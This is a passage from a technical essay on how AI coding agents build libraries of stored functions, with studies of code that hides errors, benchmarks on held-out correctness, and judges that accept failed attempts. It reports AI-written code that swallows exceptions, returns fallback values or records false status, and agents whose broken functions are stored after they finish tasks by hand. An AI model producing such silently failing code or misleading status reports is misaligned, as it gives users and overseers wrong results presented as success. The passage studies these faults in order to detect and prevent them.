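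The same thing happens in small functions. If the sales file has no "amount" column, Python raises an exception called `KeyError`. Code that reports only the exception's text, with `str(e)`, will print `'amount'` and nothing else. It is better to add what the current layer knows and keep the original exception:

```python
except ValueError as e:
    raise ValueError(
        f"{path}: cannot read date {row['date']!r} as {date_format}"
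    ) from e
```

`from e` attaches the original error to the new one, but only within a single Python program. Once an error is sent over a network or to a model, only its text remains, so the message has to include the cause.

### Checks that passed without running

Wu's system also had hundreds of automatic checks on its own condition, and some of them were not working. The program that ran the checks looked for each one's code in a particular field of a settings file. For 67 checks, the code was in a field with a different name, so the program executed an empty piece of text. This does nothing and raises no exception, so all 67 checks passed for months. With invented field names, the fault could look like this:

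```python
exec(check.get("code", ""))
```

The empty text is a fallback value. If the program had used `check["code"]`, which has no fallback, it would have stopped with a `KeyError` at the first such check.

The summary of the results was also faulty. It counted only checks with the status "fail", but a check that crashed had the status "error", so the summary showed no problems when some checks had never finished. Counting passes would have been safer, because any check that did not pass, whatever the reason, would have left the count below the total.

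Counting passes wouldn't have caught the 67 empty checks, though. Wu discovered them while testing a new check, which still passed after Wu deliberately broke what it was supposed to protect. Wu's team now tests every new check this way. The same method works for the error handling in a stored function. For example, a test can give the function a file with one unreadable date and confirm that it reports an error.

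Tests and checks kept passing during most of the 22 incidents that Wu analysed, and a person reading the system's output eventually found about 70% of the silent failures. Wu selected incidents that the automatic checks had missed, so the figure is weak evidence of how many problems those checks prevent. The study covers a single system over eight weeks, so it shows how errors get hidden in a working agent but not how often this happens elsewhere. Wu and an AI assistant, Claude, operated the system and classified the incidents, and no independent person reviewed the classification.

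### How often language models write such code

The most direct comparison is *AIRA* (Parris, 2026), which presents a program that scans code for 15 patterns that can hide a failure. One pattern is a function that catches an exception while saving data but still returns the status "ok". The program checks for 13 patterns automatically, without running the code, and leaves the other two to a human reviewer.

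Parris compared 955 files attributed to AI coding agents with 955 files written by people. The groups matched in programming language and file size, and the human group had at most four files from any one project. The AI files had 415 serious findings, or 0.435 per file, and the human files had 231, or 0.242 per file. One file can have several findings, so the share of AI files with a serious finding could be lower than 43.5%.

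| Pattern | AI files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions caught and hidden | 263 | 185 |
| Safety relaxed in some environments | 23 | 13 |
| Scattered fallbacks | 33 | 35 |
| Return values that blur "nothing found" and "failed" | 30 | 32 |
| Unsupervised background tasks | 80 | 96 |

The difference between AI-written and human-written files is clearest for swallowed exceptions. The two groups were about equal on fallbacks and ambiguous return values, and the human-written files did worse on background tasks. If the scanner were only reacting to the style of AI code, the AI-written files would probably do worse on most patterns.

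Most of the stored functions described so far are in Python, where the evidence is mixed. In the main comparison, AI-written Python files had more than twice as many serious findings per file as human-written ones (0.293 against 0.129). An earlier pilot with 100 Python files in each group found almost no difference (0.11 against 0.12). The pilot's human-written files, across all languages, came from only 21 projects, so the main comparison deserves more weight, but nobody else has repeated it.

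The design has other limits. Parris developed both the scanner and the theory it tests. The severity ratings are rules of thumb, and some flagged code may be deliberate and harmless. The study also didn't match the groups by what their software does, and a web server may need more error handling than a calculation. Most importantly, the scanner counts suspicious patterns and doesn't measure how often the code returns a wrong value.

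In an older study, the main weakness was instead missing checks, such as a test for an empty input. *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested four small open models on 230 Java tasks. On average, 43.1% of the code that compiled was less robust than the human version, and missing checks made up over 90% of the problems. Code that catches exceptions appeared in only 1% to 3% of the models' answers, about as often as in the human code. Those models wrote single functions and are far weaker than today's coding agents, so the study is mainly useful as history. It does show that code that swallows no exceptions can still lack the checks that would raise an error.

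Jamie Twiss described an informal test in *IEEE Spectrum* in January 2026. He asked AI models to deal with code that used a column missing from the data, and they returned code with an invented column in its place. The code ran, but its results were meaningless. The test was small, so it can show that the behaviour occurs but not how common it is, and newer models have since replaced the ones he tried.

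In a sales file, an invented column could easily go unnoticed. Suppose the "amount" column is missing and a model fills it with row numbers. A file with 30 rows, all from April, would then give a total of 1 + 2 + ... + 30 = 465 for the month, which looks normal for a small shop.

A second model may miss such code in a review. Parris gave a language model three files, one at a time, and asked it to apply the same checks as the scanner. For two of the files, the model passed all 15 checks that the scanner had failed. For the third, it agreed with the scanner on five out of seven. The scanner's verdicts may be wrong, and three files are very few. Still, a library that relies on a model to decide which functions to admit could add a simple search for `except` blocks that neither raise nor report an error.

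### Possible causes

None of this evidence explains why models write code that hides errors. Parris proposes that training on human ratings encourages it, because people rate a program that crashes lower than one that returns something. Twiss suspects the cause is training on whether users accept the code. Both ideas are plausible, since code that swallows exceptions looks finished, but neither author tested them. Parris suggests comparing a model before and after this kind of training on the same tasks, which would be a much better test than comparing finished code.

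Instructions may also play a part. Guidance on creating skills for Claude, published by its developer Anthropic, recommends that the scripts included with skills handle errors themselves (version of 8 September 2026, under "Solve, don't defer"). In its good example, a function that reads a file prints a message and returns an empty string if the file is missing or the function lacks permission to read it. If the file is missing, the function also creates an empty one. The bad example opens the file and lets any error reach Claude.

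So Anthropic does recommend a default for a missing file. The function prints a message, so the failure isn't completely silent, and an empty file is a sensible start for something like a list of notes. But the message is easy to lose. A function that calls this one receives only the empty text. If the caller redirects the script's output to a file, as another example in the guidance does, the message ends up in the data, much like the error text in Wu's cache. On the second call the empty file exists, so the function returns empty text and prints no message. If that file was supposed to contain the April sales, `total_april_sales` then finds no rows and returns 0.

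The same guidance also recommends explicit error handling, and validation scripts that print specific messages, such as the name of a missing field and a list of the available ones. For a missing input file, following that advice is safer than using its suggested default. Even catching every exception does little harm if the code then reports the failure. An example script in *creating skills*, a documentation page from another developer, does this by printing the error to the error stream and exiting with status 1, the usual signal that a program has failed.

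### Fallbacks with a status that the caller cannot miss

There are good reasons to continue after an error. A job that reads 10,000 invoices overnight shouldn't stop because one file is damaged. Some data is also optional. A product list is still useful without one of its photos, so a program should still produce it. Wu's system also depends on fallbacks, switching to another provider when the usual one is down so that its daily reports continue.

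A function can meet these needs and still report the failure by returning the degraded result with a status that the caller cannot miss. A log entry is not enough. One part of Wu's system couldn't find a settings file and ran without its filter for five days. It logged the problem, but nobody read the entry.

Adding a separate warning to the result is better, but a caller can still take the number and ignore the warning. The next version of the sales function avoids this by using a different name for an incomplete total.

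```python
def total_sales_for_month(path, year, month, date_format):
    total = 0
    unreadable = []
    with open(path) as f:
        for line, row in enumerate(csv.DictReader(f), start=2):
            try:
                date = datetime.strptime(row["date"], date_format)
            except ValueError:
                unreadable.append((line, row["date"]))
                continue
            if date.year == year and date.month == month:
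                total += int(row["amount"])
    if unreadable:
        return {"status": "partial", "partial_total": total,
                "unreadable": unreadable}
    return {"status": "complete", "total": total}
```

With the British format, the function returns the status "complete" and a total of 600. With the American format, it returns the status "partial", a partial total of 400, and a message that line 5 contains the unreadable date 14/04/2026. In that case, code that reads `result["total"]` without checking the status raises a `KeyError` instead of continuing with an incomplete total.

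The caller shouldn't treat the 400 as a correct total with one sale missing, because the function also misread the other three dates and none of the 400 belongs to April. One unreadable date in four probably means the format is wrong, while one in 10,000 is more likely to be a typing error. A long job can continue after a few failures and stop once their share passes a limit set in advance. It also needs to count the rows it read, or a file with no rows will produce a "complete" total of 0.

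The recorded status must depend on what happened during the run. In another of Wu's incidents, a weekly review used a language model to write a summary. When the call to the model failed, a fallback assembled text from leftover headings, but the job still recorded that the model had written it, because the code set that value to true on every run. The reviews looked normal enough that the problem went unnoticed for weeks.

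## Why a solved task does not show that the function is correct

Many systems store a function because the agent solved the task that produced it. This is weak evidence that the function is correct. A task usually runs the function on only one input, and the agent can solve the task even when the function fails, by noticing the failure and doing the work another way.

The April sales function is an example of the first gap, because running it on the American file did not test how it would read a British one. If a function is right for half of all inputs, it will pass a test on one random input half the time. It is more likely to pass on the input from the original task, because the agent could keep changing the code until it worked on that input.

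Because of the second gap, a system can store a function that has never worked. Suppose the agent writes a sales function that looks for a column called "amount", but the column in the file is called "total". The function stops with an error. The agent then opens the file, adds up its three rows itself and reports the right figure. A system that checks only the final answer will count the task as solved and may store the function.

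### EvolveTool-Bench and its 222 functions

*EvolveTool-Bench* (Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, 2026) tests the functions separately from the tasks. It has nine sessions of 11 tasks each. In each session, three tasks use functions supplied at the start, two need a new function, and two are variants where the agent can reuse it. One task combines several functions, one checks that an earlier ability still works, and two use difficult inputs. Five sessions use invented data formats, which a model can't know from its training. Three have numerical tasks, such as fitting a curve to data, and in one the agent has to request data from a simulated web server.

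The main trial used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and ran eight of the nine sessions three times each, leaving out the web-server session. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy counted only tasks whose answers a program could check, which left 51 per run. They compared three protocols for writing functions. In One-Shot, the model writes a function and keeps it without testing it. In the CREATOR-style protocol, the model decides whether it needs a function, writes it, and rewrites it if necessary. The ToolMaker-style protocol runs the code in an isolated environment, diagnoses problems and rewrites the function.

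Kaliyev and Maryanskyy then ran each function they had preserved on 10 to 22 *held-out inputs*, test inputs that the agent did not see when it wrote the function.

| Protocol | Functions preserved | No correct held-out answer | Average correctness | Average robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Shot | 119 | 119 | 0.000 | 0.518 |
| ToolMaker-style | 19 | 19 | 0.000 | 0.526 |
| CREATOR-style | 84 | 77 | 0.049 | 0.536 |
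| All | 222 | 215 | 0.018 | 0.525 |

Of the 222 functions, 215 (96.8%) got every held-out input wrong, yet the agents solved 31% to 34% of the checked tasks in the same sessions. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy attribute the difference to the inputs. A task checks the one call it needs, on an input much like the one the model wrote the function for, while the held-out inputs cover everything the function is supposed to handle.

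One CREATOR-style function fits this explanation well. It was written to decode one of the invented formats, and the agent solved half of the checked tasks in that session. The agent reused the function once, correctly. Nothing in the session showed a fault, but the function did not give a correct result for any held-out input.

The totals are harder to interpret. About two thirds of the checked tasks failed, so many of the 222 functions probably came from failed tasks. The 96.8% figure doesn't separate those from the functions that came from solved tasks, so it doesn't show how many functions would be wrong if an agent stored them only after solving the task.

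Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also describe a case from a separate trial with Sonnet, a larger Claude model. The agent wrote `decode_abr_format` for one of the binary formats. The session's task success was 0.95, but the function's held-out correctness was 0.00. Their claim that the function drove the session's success seems too strong, since only five of the 11 tasks involved this format, and the agent reused the function only twice, once correctly and once incorrectly. The function had also scored only 0.50 on the agent's own tests, which was already a warning. Still, the case shows that a session can score almost perfectly on its tasks while its library holds a function that fails every held-out test.

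### Wrong logic or a mismatched format

A faulty function usually gets some inputs right. When 215 functions get none right, the tests deserve a closer look.

A test passes arguments to a function and compares the result with an expected value, so the function has to accept arguments and return results in the form the test uses. The last version of the April sales function returns `{"status": "complete", "total": 600}`. Tests that expect a plain number, such as 600, would fail for every file, even when the total is correct. The same can happen if a test passes in text where the function expects raw bytes.

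Kaliyev and Maryanskyy wrote their tests before any of the functions existed. They see this as a strength because the tests could not be aimed at a particular function's weaknesses. But the tests also could not allow for the form each function used, so a mismatch was quite possible unless the task prescribed that form exactly.

They also wrote reference implementations by hand, which scored 1.00 on the tests for all 16 capabilities, the benchmark's term for the jobs a function might do. This check found two test entries that no function could have passed, but fixing them didn't change the score of any agent-written function. The perfect score shows that the tests can be passed, but a person who writes a reference implementation knows what form the tests expect, so it doesn't rule out a mismatch between that form and the agents' functions.

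The seven CREATOR-style functions that got something right are better evidence against a mismatch. A function that checks records against a schema (a description of what each record must contain) scored 1.00 in all three repetitions, so the tests could call at least one kind of agent-written function and read its result. But this is one capability out of 16, and three of the seven successes may be the same function written three times.

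Two functions from the Sonnet trials show why the question stays open. The first, `compute_crc32`, calculates a standard checksum, a number that reveals whether data has been damaged. It scored 0.00 for correctness and 1.00 for robustness. The printed code returns -1 whenever the input is not raw bytes:

```python
if not isinstance(data, bytes):
    return -1
```

If the tests supplied the data as text, the function would return -1 every time without crashing, which would produce exactly these scores. The second function, `hmac_sha256`, signs a message using a method that Python's standard library provides. It also scored 0.00 for correctness, which is surprising for such a common calculation.

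These zeros may have another cause. In the main trial, when a task involved several capabilities, its functions had to pass the tests for all of them. A small helper that correctly computes a checksum could therefore fail because it can't decode a whole file. The two functions may still have made wrong calculations, but a score of zero doesn't prove it.

A mismatched format is still a fault in a library, because a later caller can run into it too. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a benchmark for agents that create tools, warns that small ambiguities, such as optional fields or undocumented edge cases, can lead to repeated execution errors. Those errors are at least visible, whereas the -1 from `compute_crc32` is worse because the caller may mistake this fallback value for a checksum.

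The robustness scores also weaken the claim that the faulty functions "execute cleanly". Robustness here is the share of deliberately difficult inputs on which a function doesn't crash. The average was 0.525, so the functions failed visibly on nearly half of these inputs. The score doesn't show how often they crashed on ordinary inputs. It also doesn't measure correctness, since a function that returns -1 for every input would have perfect robustness.

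Even the Sonnet function may not have failed silently. It scored 0.00 for generality, which an earlier version of the paper defines as the share of held-out inputs that produce valid output. If that definition still applied, the function produced no valid output for any of those inputs, and a caller might have noticed.

Some of the Sonnet scores also look odd. The paper prints four functions as examples of correct code, and all four score exactly 0.50 for correctness, robustness and generality. The identical scores could be a coincidence, but 0.50 could also be a default value for functions that the tests did not really measure.

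The main trial used only one small model, and a stronger one might do much better. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy adapted the protocols to their own tasks and warn against treating the results as an evaluation of the original systems. The original ToolMaker starts from published research code, which these tasks did not supply. Most of its functions passed every test on new inputs.

Ordinary software repair offers another comparison. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stronger tests for code repairs by 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (about 20%) of the 11,041 repairs that had passed the original tests. The best agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. These repairs had already passed a set of tests, so a lower failure rate is expected.

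The 215 zeros are therefore best read as an upper limit on how many of these functions had wrong logic throughout. Reading a few dozen of the rejected outputs would show how many were correct but in the wrong form. The benchmark saves its functions' source code, so this check would take fairly little work.

### Functions that fail verification and are stored anyway

Web agents provide evidence for the second gap. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Agent Skill Induction (ASI), the method that produced the refund function with the fixed complaint. The agent works through WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of websites such as a shop and a discussion forum. It doesn't get the correct answers while it works, so a language model judges which attempts succeeded.

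When the judge accepts an attempt, a model turns parts of it into Python functions and the system verifies them in a second run. In the paper's example, the agent had searched a shop's reviews for the word "satisfied" and reported the answer 2. The system rewrote these steps to call two new functions, one that opened the reviews and one that searched them. It also deleted the final step, which sent "2" to the user, because that step would have produced the right answer even if both functions had failed. The agent then had to complete the task from where the functions left off.

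ASI stores the new functions that the second run used if three conditions hold:

- The judge accepts the result.
- The run called at least one new function.
- Every function call changed the page.

Deleting the old answer was sensible, but it doesn't stop the agent from making up for a function's mistakes with ordinary clicks. Suppose a function should open a menu, choose "Reviews" and start a search, but it fails after opening the menu. Opening the menu changed the page, so the third condition holds. The agent then chooses "Reviews" and runs the search itself, the judge accepts the answer, and the broken function enters the library.

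Hajimiri and colleagues tested ASI with newer models in 2026 and counted how often this happened. They recorded a first-step failure when a new function failed before the agent's second action. The next table gives averages per run. The last column is the number of failures multiplied by the share that the judge accepted.

| Model and site | Attempts to add functions | First-step failures | Accepted anyway | Doubtful additions |
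|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, Shopping | 44.3 | 32.0 | 54.2% | 17.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Reddit | 25.0 | 12.3 | 45.9% | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Admin | 51.7 | 22.7 | 47.1% | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Shopping | 58.0 | 19.3 | 69.0% | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Reddit | 30.0 | 9.0 | 59.3% | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Admin | 64.3 | 6.3 | 63.2% | 4.0 |

With GPT-5.4-mini on the shopping site, about 17 doubtful functions per run could enter the library. Only about 12 attempts got past the first step without a failure, so even if ASI stored a function from each of those, more than half of the additions would be doubtful. Gemini 3 Flash wrote functions that failed less often, but the judge accepted a larger share of the failures. Gemini's lowest rate was on Admin, the shop's administration pages, where about 6% of attempts ended in a doubtful addition.

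A doubtful function may still be correct. A common cause of failure was that an element's ID number changed when the page reloaded for the second run. Such a function may work later if the caller passes the current number. Other functions are nearly impossible to call correctly because they need the ID of an element that appears only after an earlier click.

Many of these functions will also produce visible errors when an agent reuses them. In one task, a customer wanted to change the delivery address of a recent order. The agent called a stored function for filling in a contact form and passed it the element ID 1381, which it had copied from the example in the function's documentation. It got error messages and could not submit the form. An agent without a library added the new address to the address book, found that the site didn't allow changes to the order itself, and reported this. The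 table therefore shows how unreliable the admission check was, but not how many silent wrong results followed.

### Why the judge missed the failures

The judge receives the agent's written reasoning and final answer, and in some setups a snapshot of the last page. It doesn't receive the pages in between or a record of which elements the agent clicked. If a function fails halfway and the agent completes the task by hand, the result can look the same as if the function had worked.

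The same limit affects tasks that involve no functions. An agent may report that it added up all of a customer's orders when it read only the first page. Hajimiri and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have the same problem given the same information. Showing the judge every page could take hundreds of thousands of tokens for a ten-step task, which may cost more than the attempt itself.

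They also found the consequences in two other methods, which store text instead of code. Agent Workflow Memory writes general instructions, called workflows, from attempts that the judge has accepted. The researchers could check which of those attempts had really succeeded because WebArena has its own scoring program, which the agent cannot use.

| Site | Learned from failed attempts, Gemini 3 Flash | Learned from failed attempts, GPT-5.4-mini |
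|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 49.5% | 52.3% |
| Reddit | 10.9% | 19.1% |
| Admin | 42.1% | 42.0% |

When the system learned a workflow on the shopping site, it learned from a failed attempt about half the time. The method removes workflows that resemble existing ones, but it doesn't check whether a workflow is correct. Even a workflow with the right general idea can lead to a wrong result. In one task, the agent had to buy the highest-rated ceiling light that met a price condition. It followed a stored workflow for sorting the products by rating and clicking the first one. The workflow didn't cover prices or tied ratings, and the agent bought the wrong light.

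The second method, ReasoningBank, stores short lessons from successes and failures. Its published counts let us calculate the judge's accuracy. With Gemini 3 Flash on the shopping site, the judge accepted 96 of 187 attempts, but 52.9% of the accepted attempts had failed. Of the 91 it rejected, 40.7% had succeeded. The judge was therefore right on 99 attempts (45 successes and 54 failures), or 53% of the total. Rejecting every attempt would have been slightly more accurate. On Reddit, the same calculation gives about 73%, so the judge's reliability depends heavily on the kind of task.

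The figures for these two methods are evidence about judges, not about code, since an agent can ignore a bad instruction. Part of the problem is easier to solve for functions. The researchers were able to count the first-step failures, so an admission check could reject, without a judge, a function whose own call failed. Better tests can also catch functions that run without an error but return a wrong value.

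### Storing a function or solving each task afresh

Because the checks are unreliable, it is unclear whether an agent should store functions at all. Creating, verifying and choosing functions takes tokens that the agent could use for its current task.

In the original evaluation of ASI, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40.4% of the WebArena tasks with ASI and 32.7% without it. But they did not give the agent without a library a matching token budget.

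Hajimiri and colleagues made that comparison with three newer models. The agents with a library could take up to 10 steps per task, and the agent without one could take up to 15. A simple program also removed duplicate text from the pages that the agent without a library read. They ran everything three times on four sites and counted all tokens, including those used to create and verify functions.

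| Model | Solved without a library | Tokens per task | Solved with ASI | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8% | 73,600 | 41.0% | 107,300 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.7% | 90,200 | 29.0% | 99,800 |
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 42.1% | 95,500 | 40.2% | 125,800 |

The agent without a library used fewer tokens than ASI and solved slightly more tasks, by two to four percentage points. Results on a single site sometimes varied by more than that between runs, but the agent without a library solved more tasks with all three models. On a set of office-software tasks, Qwen solved 55.6% without a library and 48.5% with ASI.

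The agent without a library had 15 steps and ASI had 10, which may seem unfair. With Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers also tested the agent without a library at 10 steps, with the duplicate text left in. On the administration pages, ASI solved 52.8% of tasks and this agent solved 48.7%, so stored functions can help. But at 15 steps, still with the duplicate text, the agent without a library solved 57.1% and used about 14% fewer tokens than ASI, so the extra steps were a better use of tokens than the library.

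On the shopping site, ASI with Gemini 3 Flash used 82,800 tokens per task and the agent without a library used 48,000, though both took 10 steps. About 20,500 of the extra tokens went to creating, verifying and otherwise managing functions. Most of the rest came from longer prompts, because the model has to read the list of available functions at every step.

Over 187 tasks, 20,500 tokens per task add up to about 3.8 million. ASI tried to add functions 58 times in an average run, so each attempt used about 66,000 tokens, more than solving a whole shopping task without a library. The resulting functions replaced only 2.4 basic actions on average, such as clicking a button or filling in a field. Even if it always works, a function that saves one or two steps must be used many times before it saves as many tokens as were used to add it.

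Two earlier studies on mathematics, both using older models, had already raised doubts about reuse. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) found that two systems with reported gains from a library almost never reused a function. The gains seemed to come mainly from correcting mistakes and comparing several answers to the same problem. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) found that one of these systems, LEGO-Prover, did no better than simply prompting the model when both had equal budgets.

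In SkillCraft, by contrast, a library saved GPT-5.2 most of its tokens. SkillCraft's tasks were designed with recurring steps, so a function written for one step could save work many times. WebArena's tasks are more varied, and many need only a few clicks.

Hajimiri and colleagues suggest that storing functions may be worthwhile when tasks are similar, the agent stays in use for a long time, or the functions can rely on a stable interface instead of a changing web page. Their budget comparison doesn't cover libraries that a system builds before deployment, because the system can then spread the work of building them over many later tasks. Functions that do more work are also better candidates for storing. A parser for a complicated file format may save far more than two clicks, and a person can test it against files with known contents.

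Solving each task afresh also has practical advantages. An agent without a library can work on many tasks in parallel, while an online method such as ASI needs the functions from one task before it starts the next. If a website crashes during a task, the agent without a library can repeat that task. With a library, the crash may also have prevented a useful function from being stored, which affects later tasks.

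Newly written code can also be wrong, and the agent without a library still failed more than half of the WebArena tasks. Its mistakes are less likely to repeat from task to task than those of a stored function. The comparison counts solved tasks and tokens but not silent wrong results, so anyone choosing between stored functions and new code also has to consider the work of finding and correcting those errors.

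Whether to store a function for the April sales depends on where the files come from. If one shop sends the same export every month, a tested function will soon save more work than it took to write and test. If every file comes from a different shop, with its own columns and date order, the agent has to examine each file anyway, so storing a function saves very little work.

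## Testing a function before it is stored

An agent can solve a task even if the function it wrote did not produce the answer or would fail on another input. The following procedure tests for both problems before the function enters the library.

1. Write the contract from the capability, not from the code.
2. Call the function alone, so that the agent cannot rescue it.
3. Run it on held-out inputs that someone wrote before the function existed.
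4. Change one part of the context at a time.
5. Check properties that must hold whatever the right answer is.
6. Have a different model or a person review the code and the tests.
7. Store the tests and the tested context with the code.

### Writing the contract first

For the sales function, the capability could be "add up one month's sales from a shop's export". The contract fills in the details.

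| Part of the contract | Sales function |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Full path of a CSV file with the columns "date" and "amount", a year, a month and a date format |
| Conditions | All amounts are in one currency, and each sale appears once |
| Result | A whole number, the sum of all amounts dated in that month, or 0 if there are none |
| Errors | Stops if a date does not fit the format or the file has no rows |

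Someone who wrote the contract from the first version of the code would probably record that dates start with the month. The expected April total in a test based on that contract would then be wrong for a British file.

The contract also needs to specify the form of the result, because a mismatch in form may explain some of the zero scores in EvolveTool-Bench. *SKILLFOUNDRY* (2026) describes a system that builds skill libraries from scientific resources. It includes a test of whether a contract is complete, which requires the contract to list every input, every output and every assumption about how the skill will run.

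### Calling the function alone

A short test program can start Python in an empty folder, call the function with fixed arguments and compare the result with the expected one. The web agents finished the job by hand when their functions failed. That can't happen in this test because it runs without a model, which also means it uses no tokens.

The program should make the same call twice in one session and once more in a new session. The function that counted each order once would return 120 on the first call and 0 on the second.

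Some functions need a live website or a password to run. *Learning by Doing* (2026), an account by the company Zep of its own skill library, calls running the skills impractical for a production service because each run would need an isolated environment and the application's login details. *SKILLFOUNDRY* uses synthetic data when the real resource is unavailable or expensive. A test on synthetic data can show that the function handles its inputs correctly, but not that the real website still works the way the test assumes.

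### Held-out inputs and who writes them

Each held-out input needs an expected outcome that someone worked out without running the function. In some cases, the correct outcome is an error.

| Input | Request | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The American file | April 2026, month first | 250 |
| The British file with four rows | April 2026, day first | 600 |
| The same British file | June 2026, day first | 0 |
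| The same British file | April 2026, month first | Error |
| A sale of 70 in April 2025 and one of 30 in April 2026 | April 2026 | 30 |
| Column names only | April 2026 | Error |

Tests are much less useful when a model writes them from the finished code. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis measured this in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), using 145 past code changes from three Python projects. They planted small faults, such as a reversed comparison, that the projects' own tests missed, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests from the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour, so they would fail once somebody fixed the code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault. The rest passed on both the faulty and the correct version or failed on both.

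In one example, the fault reversed a check for a missing setting in SciPy, a scientific computing library. An ordinary call then raised an error, and the model wrote a test that passed only if the call raised that error.

The tests that revealed a fault had failed on the code they were written for. Test generators normally repair or discard such tests, and Charoosaei and colleagues kept them only to count them. An agent that rewrites its tests until they all pass would therefore lose the tests that reveal faults. The percentages may not apply to stored functions, because the faults were artificial and the model was instructed to cover the changed lines, not to look for mistakes.

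Models can write good tests when they have better information. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a model's tests caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while existing tests written by people caught 17.2%. The comparison favours the model because the study looked at testing at the time of a bug fix and gave the model material related to each case, while the human tests were general.

Ma (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, gave five models a requirement in plain language without showing them the code. The expected results the models wrote agreed more with the requirement than with what the software did, although quality varied widely between models and bugs. The study covers only ten bugs in a Java library and uses older models, but it supports writing tests from the contract.

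The agent that writes a function could write the tests first, but it might still bring the same misunderstanding to both, such as assuming that every shop writes the month first in dates. Running the function on a real file and comparing the result with a total from another source, such as the shop's own monthly report, protects better against this.

A held-out input becomes less useful if the agent learns that its function failed on it, because the agent can then write a special case for that input. The test program can report which part of the contract the function broke without showing the input, and it should test any resubmitted function on some new inputs.

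### Changing one part of the context at a time

The next test repeats a call that worked and changes one condition. For most changes, the result should stay the same.

| What to change | How | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Working directory | Run from a folder that holds a different file with the same name | Same result |
| Time zone | Start Python under London and New York time | Same result |
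| Locale | Use American and German settings | Same result |
| File order | Shuffle each list of files separately | Same result, or an error |
| Row order | Shuffle the rows | Same result, or an error |
| Units | Enter 10 pounds and 4.536 kilograms, each with its unit | Same result |
| Empty input | Keep only the column names | The outcome named in the contract |

The chemistry scripts paired two lists of files by position, so a test that reverses both lists would keep every pair intact and miss the fault. Shuffling each list separately can break the pairs and change the average. With only two files in each list, a shuffle often leaves the pairs unchanged, so it helps to try several orders.

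Changing one condition at a time shows which one caused a difference. For seven conditions with one alternative each, this takes eight runs, including the original, while testing every combination would take 128. However, it misses faults that appear only when two conditions change together, for example when the locale is German and the file has decimal amounts.

These tests compare the function's results with each other, so most of them don't need a known answer, but they also can't show that the answer is right. A function that returned 0 for every file would pass every row where the result should stay the same. A function that always reads the month first in a date would also pass, because it makes the same mistake in every time zone.

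### Properties that must hold whatever the answer is

Some relations between a program's results must hold even when nobody knows the correct values. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes *metamorphic testing*, which runs a program several times on related inputs and checks whether those relations hold.

For a sales file that covers one year, the twelve monthly totals must add up to the total of the whole file.

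```python
def check_months_add_up(path, year, date_format):
    months = sum(
        total_sales_for_month(path, year, month, date_format)
        for month in range(1, 13)
    )
    with open(path) as f:
        file_total = sum(int(row["amount"]) for row in csv.DictReader(f))
    assert months == file_total, (months, file_total)
```

Suppose the agent submits a version that skips unreadable dates, in breach of the contract, and runs it on the British file with the American date format. The next table shows the result with and without the sale of 300 on 14/04.

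| File and date format | March | April | May | Sum of months | File total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rows, correct format | 0 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Four rows, wrong format | 100 | 400 | 200 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Three rows, correct format | 0 | 300 | 400 | 700 | 700 |
| Three rows, wrong format | 100 | 400 | 200 | 700 | 700 |

With four rows, the months add up to 700 and the file to 1,000, so the check fails and exposes the fault. With three rows, both totals are 700 and the check passes, although the April total is wrong. The wrong date format moved sales to other months without losing any, so the sum over all months didn't change. A declared date format or a known April total would reveal the error. The row order is at most a hint, because the rows run forward in time only if the day comes first, but a shop may not sort its exports by date.

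The check works only because it calculates the file total without reading the dates. If it reused the loop that skips unreadable dates, it would get 700 both times and miss the fault with four rows as well.

A test can also generate its own files. For each file, it picks random sales, calculates the total for each month, writes the dates with the day first, and calls the function with that format. It can do this for thousands of different files and compare the function's totals with the correct ones. This shows that the function reads dates in the format it is given, but not that a later caller will pass the right format, which has to be checked when the agent calls the function.

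Consistent unit errors are hard to catch by testing properties. For example, a version of the gas function might accept temperatures in Celsius but not convert them to kelvin. Doubling the pressure still halves the volume, as it should, so that check passes. Comparing the output with a known value exposes the error. One mole of gas takes up about 22.4 litres at 0 °C and normal air pressure, but this function returns 0.

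*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) derives such limits mathematically for programs that look for the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. For instance, a larger budget can never make the best plan worse. In a typical failure report, raising a budget from 200 to 401 worsened the result from 3,540 to 3,890, which proves the program is faulty.

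Li and Hai also show that if a program gets one number wrong by a constant factor, no test that changes a single input can detect the error. Swapping two interchangeable items sometimes reveals it. Suppose a function adds up the shipping cost of two parcels at 2.50 per kilogram. For parcels of 10 and 20 kilograms, the correct cost is 75. If the function treats the second weight as pounds, it returns 47.68, or 61.34 with the parcels swapped. The order shouldn't affect the total, so the difference reveals an error. If the function treats both weights as pounds, it returns 34.02 in either order, and the swap doesn't reveal the error.

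The tests flagged none of 326 correct programs and found 56.1% of the main kinds of error. An older method, which expects the result to move by at least 5% after an extreme change, flagged 54.9% of the correct programs. A good check therefore uses relations that must hold. A relation that usually holds, such as "April sales are within 20% of March sales", is useful as a warning but is a poor reason to reject a function. Li and Hai stress that passing the tests does not prove a function is correct.

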